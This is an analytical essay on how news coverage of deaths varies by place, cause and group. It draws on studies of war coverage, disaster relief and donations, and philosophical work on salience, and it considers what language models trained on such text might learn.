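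Nearly all of this difference comes from the death tolls. The networks mentioned child victims only 16 percent more often for Ukraine, but about 38 times as many children had died in Gaza. With equal coverage, the ratio would still have been 38. As with disasters, a large ratio may mean that editors favoured one group, or only that coverage didn't rise in proportion to deaths. A model's training text would contain the same imbalance in either case.

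### Israeli and Palestinian victims

*Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) is the most detailed study of news coverage of a single war. It covers 14,280 articles published by the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English in the year after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A language model extracted every reference to civilians, assigned it to the Israeli or the Palestinian side, and classified it as a story about an individual or a statement about a group. Earlier experiments had found that people feel more for a single identifiable victim than for a large group, and give more to help one.

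The table shows the number of individual stories per 100 group references. The last column comes from a regression that accounts for similarities between references in the same article.

| Outlet | Israeli | Palestinian | Odds of an individual story, Palestinian relative to Israeli |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 16 | 8 | 41% lower |
| CNN | 13 | 9 | 29% lower |
| BBC | 20 | 12 | 15% lower |
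| Al Jazeera English | 7 | 9 | no significant difference |

In the BBC's raw figures the odds are 40 percent lower, but in the regression they are only 15 percent lower. Articles with many individual Israeli stories may account for much of the raw gap. The coverage differed mainly in how often journalists told individual stories about each group. Those about Palestinians were on average no less vivid than those about Israelis.

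AlShebli and colleagues then looked only at stories of death and injury. The three Western outlets together published about as many about Israelis as about Palestinians, and the New York Times published eight Palestinian stories for every ten Israeli ones. By the end of the year there had been about 20 Palestinian casualties for each Israeli one. The Western outlets therefore published about 20 times as many stories per Israeli casualty as per Palestinian casualty, and the New York Times about 25 times as many. Al Jazeera published eight Palestinian stories for each Israeli one, which is still two and a half times as many stories per Israeli casualty. Casualties include the injured, who outnumber the dead. Counting deaths alone, about 35 Palestinians died for each Israeli.

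The gap was smaller for casualty figures, such as "100 civilians were killed". Western outlets gave Israeli figures somewhat more than half as often as Palestinian ones, but per casualty they still gave Israeli figures more than ten times as often.

The Western outlets kept publishing Israeli casualty stories when most of the new casualties were Palestinian, and 92 percent of those stories were about 7 October. References to that day also rose and fell with Palestinian deaths (a correlation of 0.8). AlShebli and colleagues suggest that outlets often recycled Israeli stories just when Palestinian deaths peaked. The correlation may also have a simpler explanation, since articles about new strikes on Gaza often mention how the war began, and both deaths and coverage were highest in the first weeks.

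They also ran an experiment on why journalists might give two sides similar coverage when their losses are unequal. American and British participants played journalists covering an invented war in which 10 civilians had died in the stronger country and 40 in the weaker one. Each chose 10 victims to write about, so a proportional choice would include two from the stronger country. Participants assigned to the stronger country chose 3.7 on average, and those assigned to the weaker one chose 1.8. The more a participant identified with the stronger country, the more of its victims they picked. This is good evidence that identifying with one side can skew coverage, but the effect is modest. Participants assigned to the stronger country gave its dead about 2.3 times as much attention per death (3.7 of 10 victims, compared with 6.3 of 40), far less than the factor of 20 in the real coverage.

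Access may explain some of the rest, because Israel did not let foreign reporters enter Gaza freely and it is hard to write about people you can't meet. Al Jazeera had its own journalists there and showed no significant gap in individual stories. Access or sympathy could explain this, and the study doesn't separate the two.

AlShebli and colleagues call casualty numbers a "crude baseline" and expect a sudden massacre to draw more coverage per death than a toll that builds up over months. They also built a model of how many casualty figures each outlet should have published each week, but the simple counts are better evidence. The researchers themselves chose how quickly coverage fades in the model, and they made it fade more slowly for Israeli casualties than for Palestinian ones. As printed, the formula also starts from the actual number of mentions for each side, where one would expect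 the number of casualties.

### Mentions per death and the objections to them

The Centre for Media Monitoring, which belongs to the Muslim Council of Britain, published the best-known figure for this war in 2025. It found that the BBC gave each Israeli death 33 times as much coverage as each Palestinian death. BRICUP's *Meticulous analysis of BBC's systemic bias on Israeli/Palestine* (2025) reprints the executive summary. The Centre examined 3,873 articles and 32,092 broadcast segments from the first year of the war, during which 42,010 Palestinians and 1,246 Israelis died. Because about 34 times as many Palestinians died, a ratio of 33 means that the BBC's articles mentioned Israeli and Palestinian deaths almost equally often.

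David Collier (2025), a blogger who considers the BBC biased against Israel, argues that the equality is an artefact. Almost every BBC article about the war includes a stock paragraph saying that Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October. If that paragraph counts as a mention of Israeli deaths, an article otherwise entirely about Palestinian casualties counts as one mention for each side. A thousand such articles would produce a ratio of about 33 even if the BBC had reported nothing else about Israeli deaths. Collier asked the Centre whether it had counted this way and got no reply.

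TRT World's *BBC's Gaza coverage reveals staggering bias against Palestinians* gives a ratio of 30 for the articles' opening paragraphs, 16 for their headlines and 19 for broadcasts. Headlines have no room for stock paragraphs, so Collier's objection could explain about half of the 33 but probably not the remaining 16.

Collier is right that the stock paragraph is a poor measure of editorial judgment, because it reflects little of what the BBC chose to report on a given day. But it would appear hundreds of times in the training data of a language model trained on the BBC's website, unless the developers had removed repeated passages. It should therefore count as coverage for the attention hypothesis, although one sentence in a long article should count for less than the rest of the article.

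The BBC's reply was more general. A spokesperson told Middle East Eye, in *BBC coverage of Israel's war on Gaza 'systematically biased against Palestinians'*, that the broadcaster had questions about the Centre's reliance on AI and did not think counting words could measure impartiality. The second point is fair, since impartiality depends on context and accuracy as well as volume, and attention per death measures only volume.

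The Intercept's *Coverage of Gaza War in the New York Times* (2024) examined more than 1,000 articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times from the first six weeks of the war. It found eight mentions of Israelis for each Israeli death and one mention of Palestinians for every two Palestinian deaths, or 16 times as many mentions per death for Israelis. But the count includes the words "Israel" and "Israeli" in any context, so a report that an Israeli air strike had killed a Palestinian family would count as attention to Israelis.

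Edieal Pinker, a professor at Yale, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar material. Pinker found that the New York Times mentioned "Israel" more than three times as often as "Hamas". The Media Line's *Study Finds New York Times Coverage Skews Against Israel in War Reporting* says Pinker concluded that the coverage attributed most of the agency to Israel and created sympathy for the Palestinians. Only 10 percent of articles about the fighting acknowledged the deaths of Hamas fighters, according to World Israel News' *Yale professor exposes New York Times systematic minimization of Hamas Palestinian violence*. A 2024 report by the lawyer Trevor Asserson also called the BBC heavily biased against Israel, according to Byline Times' *BBC, bias and Gaza*.

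These findings can be compatible with high attention per Israeli death, because a newspaper could mention each Israeli death far more often than each Palestinian one and still present Israel as the aggressor. A model trained on its articles could then learn an unfavourable view of Israel's conduct from the same text.

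## How news coverage affects disaster relief

In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, disasters that made the American evening news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive US government relief than disasters that didn't, after adjusting for country, date and type of disaster.

Disasters that get more coverage may get more relief for other reasons. Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, and death tolls are a poor measure of severity. Two floods may each kill 100 people while only one leaves a city without clean water. Officials who already want to help can also alert the press. Influential politicians, for example, had spoken out about Somalia before the television networks decided to cover the crisis there, although people often credit television with the American intervention in 1992.

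The ideal test would assign news coverage to disasters at random. That isn't possible, but competing news changes coverage almost at random. During the Olympics, for example, a half-hour broadcast has less room for a flood in Bangladesh, but the Games don't affect how severe the flood is. If disasters during the Olympics get less relief, reduced coverage is the most likely reason. Economists call an outside influence like this an instrumental variable.

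### The Olympics and news pressure

The data cover 18 Olympic Games, from Mexico City in 1968 to Salt Lake City in 2002. The networks ran an average of 3.6 stories about the Olympics on each day of the Games, and 448 disasters happened close enough to the Games to compete for coverage. A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 percentage points less likely to receive relief. These effects are large because only about 10 percent of all disasters made the news and about 20 percent received relief.

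Eisensee and Strömberg also built a year-round measure called *news pressure*, the median number of minutes that networks gave to their first three news segments each day. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson, the top three segments averaged sixteen and a half minutes, the most of any day that year. The average for the whole period was under eight. They then averaged daily news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster, so that stories about the disaster itself would hardly affect the figure. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure (two standard deviations) lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3.

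Neither measure was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected. This is reassuring because the method would fail if busy news periods coincided with milder disasters.

These effects can be turned into a casualty ratio for relief. In the fitted equation, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of log deaths and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. The highest news pressure in the data was 14.19 minutes and the lowest was 4.42. If k₁ people die in the busiest period and k₂ in the quietest, the two disasters have the same chance of relief when

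0.0442·ln(k₁) − 0.0078·14.19 = 0.0442·ln(k₂) − 0.0078·4.42

so that k₁/k₂ = exp(0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442) = 5.6.

The extra 9.77 minutes cost a disaster 7.6 points of its chance of relief, so a storm that killed 100 people in the quietest period had the same chance as one that killed 560 in the busiest. (The paper's conclusion reverses this by mistake and says that relief was eight percent *more* likely when news pressure was highest.)

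The factor of 5.6 compares the two most extreme periods in 34 years. The same equation gives a ratio of only about 1.5 between a fairly quiet period and a fairly busy one, two standard deviations apart. For the Olympics it gives about 3.5, which Eisensee and Strömberg report as three. All of these ratios are imprecise because the standard error of the news pressure coefficient is half the coefficient. The 5.6 could plausibly be anything from just over 1 to about 30.

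### Average disasters and borderline ones

Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives an estimate of a news story's effect on relief. Eisensee and Strömberg use both the Olympics and news pressure, adjust for the numbers of people killed and affected, and estimate that a story raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25.

The ordinary comparison gives a much smaller number. Adjusting for how many people each disaster killed and affected shrinks the 29-point gap between covered and uncovered disasters to between 13 and 16 points. Unmeasured severity probably still inflates that figure, so they treat 16 points as a ceiling on the average effect. The true effect could still be higher, because mistakes in matching stories to disasters would bias the estimate downwards.

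The two estimates differ because they describe different disasters. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 was certain to get American relief with or without television, and no news story would have brought relief to a very small landslide. The Olympics can't tell us much about either, since the networks would have covered the tsunami and ignored the landslide in any week. The method only picks up disasters that make the news in a quiet week and miss it in a busy one, and these are often borderline cases for relief too. Suppose that 20 disasters in every 100 are borderline, that a story raises their chance of relief by 70 points, and that it does nothing for the other 80. The average effect is then 14 points. (The 20 is invented.)

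With a standard error of 25 points, the range runs from about 18 points to more than 100, so the data are much better evidence that coverage matters for borderline disasters than of how much it matters. Using the Olympics alone gives an estimate of 110 points, which is impossible for a change in probability. Chance could easily explain this, and the estimate doesn't differ significantly from the 74 points estimated from news pressure alone. But the Games might also reduce relief in some way that doesn't involve television, perhaps by crowding disasters out of the newspapers or distracting officials.

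Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether distracted officials could explain the effect on relief. They removed the four most politically charged Summer Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), and the effect stayed the same. They also removed the busiest third of each year for news, because a war might distract an ambassador, but a slow news week wouldn't make an ambassador more generous. This second check is weak because the resulting estimate of 85 points had a standard error of 46.

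Coverage gaps between continents have a much smaller estimated effect on relief if we use the average effect of coverage instead of its effect on borderline disasters. Disasters in Africa were 21 percentage points less likely to make the news than similar ones in Europe. Coverage raises the chance of relief by 16 points on average, so this gap lowers the chance by about 3 points. Offsetting that would take roughly twice as many deaths, compared with 45 times as many to offset the gap in coverage itself. If every disaster were borderline, offsetting the loss of relief would take about 25 times as many deaths, but most disasters aren't.

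### How much need counts

Relief also depends on need. A tenfold rise in either deaths or the number of people affected raises the chance of relief by about ten percentage points. Some of this effect comes through the news, since deadlier disasters get more coverage, and the coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much.

| | Tenfold rise in deaths | Tenfold rise in people affected |
|---|---|---|
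| Rise in chance of coverage | 11 points | 3 points |
| Rise in chance of relief | 10 points | 9 points |
| Part of the rise in relief not due to coverage, if a story adds 13 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| The same, if a story adds 68 points | 3 points | 7 points |

The last row applies the borderline effect to every disaster, so it probably overstates the role of the news. In that row, the remaining effect of deaths is too small to distinguish from zero. The number of people affected has a large effect either way, even though the networks paid it little attention, so officials must have been learning about need from other sources. Relief workers help to collect the figures, so their quality may depend on whether relief arrived.

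Disasters can receive relief without news coverage. The networks reported 4 percent of droughts, but 30 percent received American relief, a higher share than for earthquakes or volcanic disasters. Insect infestations received relief most often, at 68 percent. The networks reported only 3 percent of food shortages, and only 13 percent received relief.

### Politics and leaders' home regions

Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005) are more pessimistic in *The Politics of Humanitarian Aid*. They studied US disaster assistance from 1964 to 1995 and concluded that foreign policy and domestic factors were its "overriding determinant". Politics affected how much aid the US gave, and especially whether it gave any.

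Newspaper coverage is also strongly linked to disaster aid. *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2021) reports that each additional New York Times story about a disaster was associated with an extra half a million dollars in aid, and that Drury and colleagues calculated that one article was worth more aid than 1,500 deaths. These correlations don't establish that the coverage caused the aid, because a disaster that American officials care about for strategic reasons would get both the articles and the money. The Olympics method was designed to avoid this problem.

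Eisensee and Strömberg found that a formal alliance with the United States made no significant difference to relief. This is weaker evidence against the political account than it seems, because their equation controls for lasting differences between countries. It therefore tests only the effect of gaining or losing an alliance, as when Iran lost its alliance after 1979, and would not detect US favouritism toward a country throughout the period.

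Politics inside the affected country also influences relief. Bommer, Dreher and Perez-Alvarez (2019), in *Home Bias in Humanitarian Aid*, studied 6,228 sudden natural disasters between 1964 and 2017. American relief was 45 to 85 percent larger when a disaster hit the region where the affected country's leader was born. To rule out that leaders come from regions that need more help anyway, they compared disasters in the same area when it was and wasn't the leader's birth region. They also looked at disasters that struck just before a leader took office or just after one left.

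Whether a disaster struck the leader's birth region affected how much relief it got, but had no systematic effect on whether it got any. The bias was stronger in countries with weak bureaucracies, and American commercial or political interests didn't affect it. Bommer and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards against leaders diverting the money are missing. So two regions can receive very different amounts of aid for reasons unrelated to need or news coverage.

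### What moves private donors

Private donors seem to respond to death tolls even more than governments do. Evangelidis and van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, found that donations depended on how many people a disaster killed, not on how many survivors it affected, even though only survivors can use the money. They estimated donations at about $9,300 per person killed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors*.

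In their experiments, people also gave more to disasters with higher death tolls. This preference reversed when participants compared an earthquake that killed 4,500 people and affected 7,500 with one that killed 7,500 and affected 4,500. Replacing the vague word "affected" with "homeless" also led people to allocate money by the number of survivors in need. This suggests that donors used the death toll as a convenient measure of need, rather than because they valued the dead over the living.

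The original finding about real donations is less solid than the experimental findings. Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf, in *The donation response to natural disasters*, reanalysed the data, which included 124 disasters that attracted donations. Leaving out the 2004 tsunami alone cut the estimated donation per death by more than half. They argue for using logarithms to keep a few enormous disasters from dominating the results. The number of deaths and the number of people affected then both predict whether donors give anything. Deaths still matter more for the amount given. Ten percent more deaths brings 4.7 percent more money, while 10 percent more people affected brings 1.2 percent more, which is not statistically significant. They suggest that part of the difference may be because the number of people affected is harder to measure.

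At that rate, a disaster with ten times as many deaths raises only about three times as much money. Donations per death therefore tend to fall as disasters get deadlier, much as articles per death do. The eight deadliest disasters are an exception, since among them 10 percent more deaths brought 15 percent more money.

Publicity also affects donations. Smith and colleagues found that daily gifts to the Disasters Emergency Committee, which runs joint appeals for British charities, jumped when the Committee launched an appeal, not when the disaster happened. *Media Coverage & Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* found that an extra minute of nightly news raised online donations to a typical relief agency by 13 percent of the daily average. An extra 700-word story in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal raised them by 18 percent.

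On 2 September 2015, photographs showed the body of Alan Kurdi, a young Syrian boy, lying face down on a Turkish beach, and newspapers around the world put them on their front pages. The Syrian war had by then killed about 250,000 people, and the Swedish Red Cross had been collecting money for Syrian refugees for a month. Average daily donations to its appeal rose from 34,000 kronor in the week before the photographs to 1.9 million in the week after, a 55-fold increase. They fell to 405,000 kronor in the second week and 58,000 by the sixth, when they were no longer reliably different from their level before the photographs.

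The need remained, since the number of Syrians seeking asylum in Sweden stayed high throughout. But some of the response lasted. The number of people signing up for monthly donations rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and nearly all of them were still giving in January. The data include no comparison group, and other reporting on refugees appeared alongside the photographs, so the image may not explain the whole increase. Still, publicity almost certainly caused such a large and sudden rise, because the death toll had been climbing for years without any similar effect.

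### What aid officials say

The American data don't show how news coverage leads to relief. Voters might lobby for it, politicians might want good publicity, or officials might treat coverage as a sign of public concern. Between April 2019 and September 2020, Scott and colleagues interviewed officials about this, speaking to 30 senior staff at 16 large donors, including the United States and the European Commission. Together, these donors supplied more than 90 percent of the funding for the UN's humanitarian plans and appeals in 2020.

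More than half of the officials said intense coverage had led their department to spend more emergency money on a crisis. Four others said this hadn't happened to them but was plausible, and three thought it impossible. The pressure came mostly through ministers. One official described a minister announcing a contribution within hours of an earthquake, before anyone knew where the money would go. Another said the political imperative was to have funding within "24 or 48 hours", even for a cyclone that left little need for foreign help.

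Donors responded to the volume and suddenness of coverage in their own national media. Foreign outlets influenced them only if the domestic press picked up their stories, and social media hardly influenced them. The crisis itself didn't have to be sudden. In 2017 a UN campaign about "four famines" produced a burst of coverage, and several officials said it had pushed them to find money for countries outside their priorities.

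But donors set 70 to 90 percent of their humanitarian spending once a year, separately from emergency money, and the officials said that news didn't influence those annual decisions. They had more time to gather evidence, and ministers and journalists took little interest. Low coverage could even help a crisis get funding. Most donors set aside money for "forgotten crises", and the European Commission reserves 15 percent of its humanitarian funding for them. The index that almost all donors use to identify such crises includes low media coverage as one of four equally weighted criteria.

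Nearly all the officials interviewed considered the influence of the news improper, which gives them a reason to play it down. This makes them more credible when they admit that news affects emergency money, and less credible when they deny that it affects their annual budgets. Many also believed that news swayed other governments' annual budgets but not their own.

Studies of UN appeals cast some doubt on the denials. Rost and Clarke (2025), in *Why do governments fund some humanitarian appeals but not others?*, measured the share of its requested money that each appeal received. Need, donors' strategic interests and media coverage all predicted funding, and coverage was the most consistent predictor. Among the measures of need, hosting more refugees predicted better funding, but having more displaced people did not.

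Dellmuth and Rost found in *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* that, between 2000 and 2021, appeals for crises with about 100,000 news articles a year received a share of the requested money 24 percentage points higher than appeals for crises with 100 articles a year. The difference averages roughly 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in coverage.

These studies adjust for many differences between crises, but they have no natural experiment like the Olympics to separate the effect of coverage from the effects of whatever caused it. Aid agencies also generate some of the coverage. According to the University of East Anglia, where Scott works, the UN's humanitarian office now "targets and times" its communications to influence donors, partly because of the interviews. An agency that campaigns hard for one crisis may increase press coverage of it while also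 lobbying governments directly, and both can raise funding for the crisis.

The appeals data also end before the recent aid cuts by the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, and it's unclear how smaller budgets affect the influence of news. Governments might protect their annual plans and have less emergency money left for crises in the news, or ministers might save what remains for crises that voters have heard of. Funding is still uneven. In 2025 the UN's plan for Ukraine received six times as large a share of the money it needed as the plan for Honduras did. News coverage could help explain the gap, but so could donors' strategic interest in Ukraine.

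## Whether unequal coverage means unequal value

The 45-fold gap between African and European disasters measures how much less Americans value African lives only if people give deaths attention in proportion to how much they value the lives. Researchers can measure attention, but they have to assume that it follows value, and that assumption works poorly when applied to causes of death.

The New York Times gave each homicide about 450 times as much attention as each death from heart disease, but hardly anyone believes that one murder victim's life is worth those of 450 heart patients. Most readers are far more likely to die of heart disease than to be murdered, so if they valued lives in proportion to coverage, they would be putting a very low value on their own. Murder victims are younger on average, and counting lost years of life would give them more weight, but that might justify only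 a factor of five or so.

Our World in Data exists to cover the world's largest problems and presumably doesn't value heart patients' lives less than others, yet it admits that its own articles don't match the scale of those problems either. It expects that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business.

### What else raises coverage

Media scholars call the qualities that make a story worth running *news values*. Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed an influential list in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), a study of how the Norwegian press reported foreign events. Harcup and O'Neill tested that list in *What Is News?* (2001), using the lead stories on the pages of three British newspapers, the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph, over one month in 1999. They concluded that a story generally needs at least one of ten qualities: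 powerful people or institutions, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance to the audience, a link to a story already in the news, or a fit with the paper's own agenda.

In Harcup and O'Neill's list of news values, a high death toll counts towards magnitude and bad news. The list doesn't include the worth of the victims' lives, though relevance comes close, since it covers groups and nations that seem relevant to the audience. Harcup and O'Neill based the list on printed stories, which they acknowledge may reveal as much about how journalists treated a story as about why they chose it.

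Rare deaths are surprising. *News values*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, defines surprise as a departure from the norm, and deaths from heart disease are too common to qualify. Sudden deaths also fit publication schedules. Galtung and Ruge proposed that an event becomes news more easily if it unfolds between one edition and the next, as an earthquake does, rather than over a longer period, like a famine.

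A murder may lead to a search, an arrest and a trial, each of which gives reporters something new to write about, whereas a fatal stroke seldom leads to more than an obituary. A death can also be more useful to know about if it had a culprit or a preventable cause. *Salience principles for democracy*, by the philosopher Susanna Siegel (2021), describes professional journalism as following an "importance principle" of drawing attention to what is important for the public to know. If a bridge collapses because inspectors took bribes, readers can demand better inspections. An editor could reasonably give that collapse more space than a lightning strike that killed as many people, while valuing all the victims equally.

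Coverage also depends on whether reporters can reach the story. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) list access and deadlines among the influences on story selection. They also cite the media scholar Sigurd Allern's proposal that newsrooms tend to avoid stories that are expensive to pursue and favor those that come with a well-prepared press release or a photo opportunity. A flood near a capital city, with an airport and press officers, is cheaper to cover than one in a valley without roads. Luck matters too, since an editor may revive a discarded story when a planned one falls through.

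Audiences tend to prefer news from nearby, and editors can now see those preferences. Harcup and O'Neill review a study of local news sites in which about three-quarters of the stories that readers favoured were about somewhere close to them. Another study they review found that clicks affected which stories the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands selected. Readers can prefer local news without thinking that distant victims matter less. They may read about a fatal fire in the next street because their own building could have the same faulty wiring.

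Some evidence on foreign news fits these explanations better than it fits a fixed value for each nationality. Nigeria needed more deaths than Russia to get the same American coverage, and Cai and colleagues found that the ratio of Nigerian to Russian deaths needed was about twice as high for terrorist attacks as for natural disasters. If the ratio measured the value of a Nigerian life, it shouldn't double when the cause of death changes, although the estimates may be too rough for the doubling to mean much. Diplomatic ties between two countries also predicted English and Spanish coverage of terrorist attacks but not of natural disasters, which is easier to explain if editors treat attacks as political news than if they are weighing the victims.

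### Why coverage can't identify a value weight

Suppose that attention per death is the product of four factors:

A = v · s · a · c

Here v is the value weight that editors and readers give the victims, s is how surprising the deaths are, a is how easily reporters can get to the story, and c is how close the victims are to the audience. Suppose that deaths in one region, North, get 45 times as much attention as deaths in another, South. (This number is used only for convenience, since the published figure of 45 is a casualty ratio, which is a different quantity.) The table gives two invented explanations, with each factor shown as the ratio of North to South.

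| Factor, North relative to South | Equal value weights | Unequal value weights |
|---|---|---|
| Value weight | 1 | 5 |
| Surprise | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 3 | 3 |
| Closeness | 5 | 1 |
| Attention per death | 45 | 45 |

Both columns produce the same coverage. So would a value weight of 0.5 with a closeness of 10, although people would then value lives in South twice as much as lives in North while reading 45 times as much about each death in North. Coverage alone therefore can't identify the value weight, or even show which group people value more. More articles would only make the estimate of 45 more precise.

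To identify it, a researcher needs either separate measurements of the other factors or deaths that differ in little except who died. Siegel cites a case from Kansas City that comes close. Donald Hoffman, later an architecture critic at the Kansas City Star, started out as a reporter at police headquarters and recalled being told to ignore murders and traffic deaths if the victims were Black. These deaths happened in the same city as white people's deaths, from the same causes, and the same reporter could easily have learned of both, so surprise and access can't explain the difference. An editor might have cited closeness, arguing that white readers weren't interested, but a lack of interest in victims who live across town is hard to distinguish from valuing them less.

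The case also points to a weakness in the model, which treats value as separate from the other three factors. Access depends partly on where news organisations post correspondents, and they may have chosen the places whose people they cared about. Surprise can depend on value too. *Making Womanness Striking* (2024), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, explains that women in philosophy stand out because they are uncommon and also depart from what people think a philosopher should be. Similarly, an audience that has come to accept that people in some countries die young may find those deaths less surprising than equally common deaths that it considers an outrage.

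According to Harcup and O'Neill, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall made an even broader version of this criticism in 1973. He suggested that news values themselves belong to an ideological way of seeing the world that favours powerful elites. If he was right, researchers who find no gap after adjusting for access, surprise and closeness may have adjusted away some of the unequal value they wanted to detect.

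### Whether unequal attention can be wrong in itself

A value weight concerns choices, but several philosophers argue that attention can be objectionable whatever people choose or believe. Munton (2021), in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, argues that prejudice can consist entirely in how easily different pieces of information come to mind. Someone whose information is all accurate can still be prejudiced because it is "unduly organised" around a social group.

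*Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, an interview write-up from the podcast Hear This Idea, gives two examples. Esther is an unexceptional child whose parents know her faults but think first of her virtues. Their love consists partly in this ordering, which requires no false beliefs. When Mary hears the word "Muslim", she thinks of terrorist attacks she saw on the news, although she knows many less negative things about Muslims that are just as true. Newspapers cover terrorism so heavily that they could easily produce Mary's pattern of thought.

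One objection is that this stretches the word "prejudice" too far. In *On Prejudice*, Vinten (2025) describes typical accounts, on which a prejudice is a judgement that someone keeps despite knowing things that should change it, and the person is at fault for keeping it. Mary has no such judgement and didn't decide what the news would cover. But Munton's view allows for prejudice without blame, and the typical account has critics, including the philosopher Endre Begby. The word "undue" is a bigger difficulty, because everyone recalls some facts more easily than others, and a counterterrorism officer probably should think of attacks quickly. Munton defines undue organisation by standards of knowledge and reasoning, so even a clear case of it needn't mean that the person counts anyone's life for less.

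In *Harmful salience perspectives*, Whiteley (2022) makes a similar argument about harm. Terry, an invented character, remembers men mainly for their faces and what they say, and women mainly for their bodies. He notices what women say, but it is less prominent in his mind. Whiteley argues that this can harm women by activating stereotypes, and that it is also harmful in itself because it pushes their agency and personality into the background. A real example is Monika Korra, who survived a kidnapping and rape and wanted people to know her as a runner, not as a rape victim.

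This argument doesn't always favour more coverage of neglected deaths. If foreign audiences hear about a country only when its people are starving, starvation becomes the most prominent thing about those people, and more famine reports could make that worse. By Whiteley's standard, the country's people might gain more from reports about their elections or musicians.

It is also unclear how far the argument extends to distant strangers. Whiteley defines harm as a setback to something in which a person has a stake. A flood victim in Bangladesh may have had no stake in whether American viewers were thinking about Bangladesh. Survivors do have a stake in relief, but if they lose it, the harm comes from the effects of inattention, not from inattention itself. Whiteley accepts that harm depends on context, since a doctor may properly attend to a patient's body, and leaves open whether this kind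 of harm wrongs anyone.

Siegel's argument deals most directly with news of deaths. In 1977 a flood in Kansas City killed 25 people, eight of them Black residents. The Star and its sister paper called it "The Plaza Flood", after the Country Club Plaza, and wrote mainly about property damage there. The Kansas City Call, a Black newspaper, printed stories and photographs of the eight. It also reported that 25 horses had drowned at a riding club, and estimated that 250 young people had lost their place to learn riding.

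Siegel argues that a newspaper treats some residents as less than equal members of the political community when it leaves out their losses, because it addresses the same public when it reports deaths as when it reports elections. Leaving them out also undermines trust, since you have little reason to trust people across town with decisions that affect you if they can't recognise your losses as losses.

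One objection to Siegel's argument is that it applies to people who share a democracy, while the largest measured gaps are between foreign countries. American networks don't deny Bangladeshis political equality with Americans by ignoring a flood. Siegel draws on John Dewey's idea that a public includes everyone a decision affects, and American relief decisions affect Bangladeshis, but Siegel's examples of reporting on deaths are all domestic. The argument is also about whether a newspaper presents each death as a loss. A newspaper could do that for every group and still publish many more articles per death for some groups.

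### What a perfect predictor would have to learn

To predict news text perfectly, a model would have to learn which deaths journalists report and at what length. It would have to learn, for example, that an eruption that kills one person can get more articles than an earthquake that kills 41.

Much simpler models can already learn some of editors' judgments about prominence. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict, from the text of two stories on the same homepage, which one the editors had made more prominent. The best model for the New York Times, trained on about 75,000 pairs, predicted which story took up more space with a score of 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. The models for Breitbart, a right-wing outlet, and Mother Jones, a left-wing one, agreed unusually closely when they ranked the same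 articles, although Breitbart's was one of the least accurate. These models have learned which stories editors make more prominent, but they don't make choices about lives.

To predict perfectly how much journalists write about each death, a model needs only A, the product of the factors. Both columns of the table give the same number of articles, so a model could predict that number without containing any estimate of v.

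News text also includes editorials, interviews and readers' letters in which people express how much they care about others. To predict such text, a model may well have to represent how these people rank lives. But it can represent a ranking without adopting it, just as a historian can predict which crime reports Mussolini's government would have suppressed without wanting to suppress them. Training might still change how much the model itself values different lives, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

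Knowing how much coverage a crisis gets also doesn't determine how to act on that knowledge. Aid donors, for instance, keep an index of forgotten crises in which low coverage counts as a reason to give more.

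## What models learn from text about who dies and how

Models whose training text is public get their news coverage mostly from Common Crawl, a foundation's archive of web pages. Developers of early open datasets such as the Pile combined chosen sources, including Wikipedia and Reddit. Newer datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) taken only from Common Crawl, and their developers did not summarize the contents. Some developers still add Wikipedia separately, but it is comparatively small.

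In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small models to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as academic writing or comment sections. They then ran these models on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text from about 14.7 million websites with up to a thousand pages each and 18,500 with more. A collection like this contains newspaper reports of deaths alongside medical advice, academic papers, mortality tables and history pages.

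Some text other than news is also skewed. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares American mortality statistics with the film deaths listed on Cinemorgue, a volunteer-written wiki. Films greatly over-represent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. They under-represent women's deaths from nearly every other major cause. A model could learn this pattern from film wikis and plot summaries even with no news in its training text. On Wikipedia, North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the articles about specific places, while much of Africa has few, according to mapping studies cited in *Alignment Debt* (2025).

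### Duplicates, filters and languages

Developers discard most of the text they collect for training. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, applying simple cleaning rules and removing duplicates reduced 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Newspapers without a correspondent in a country tend to reprint agency reports, so removing duplicates may cut coverage of distant disasters more than coverage of local ones, though this is a guess.

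Quality filters then select from the remaining pages. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for their educational value, and DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues found that both filters raise the share of text about politics, health, science and history. The effect on attention per death is hard to predict, because more health text probably means more about heart disease and cancer, while more text about politics and history probably means more about wars and assassinations.

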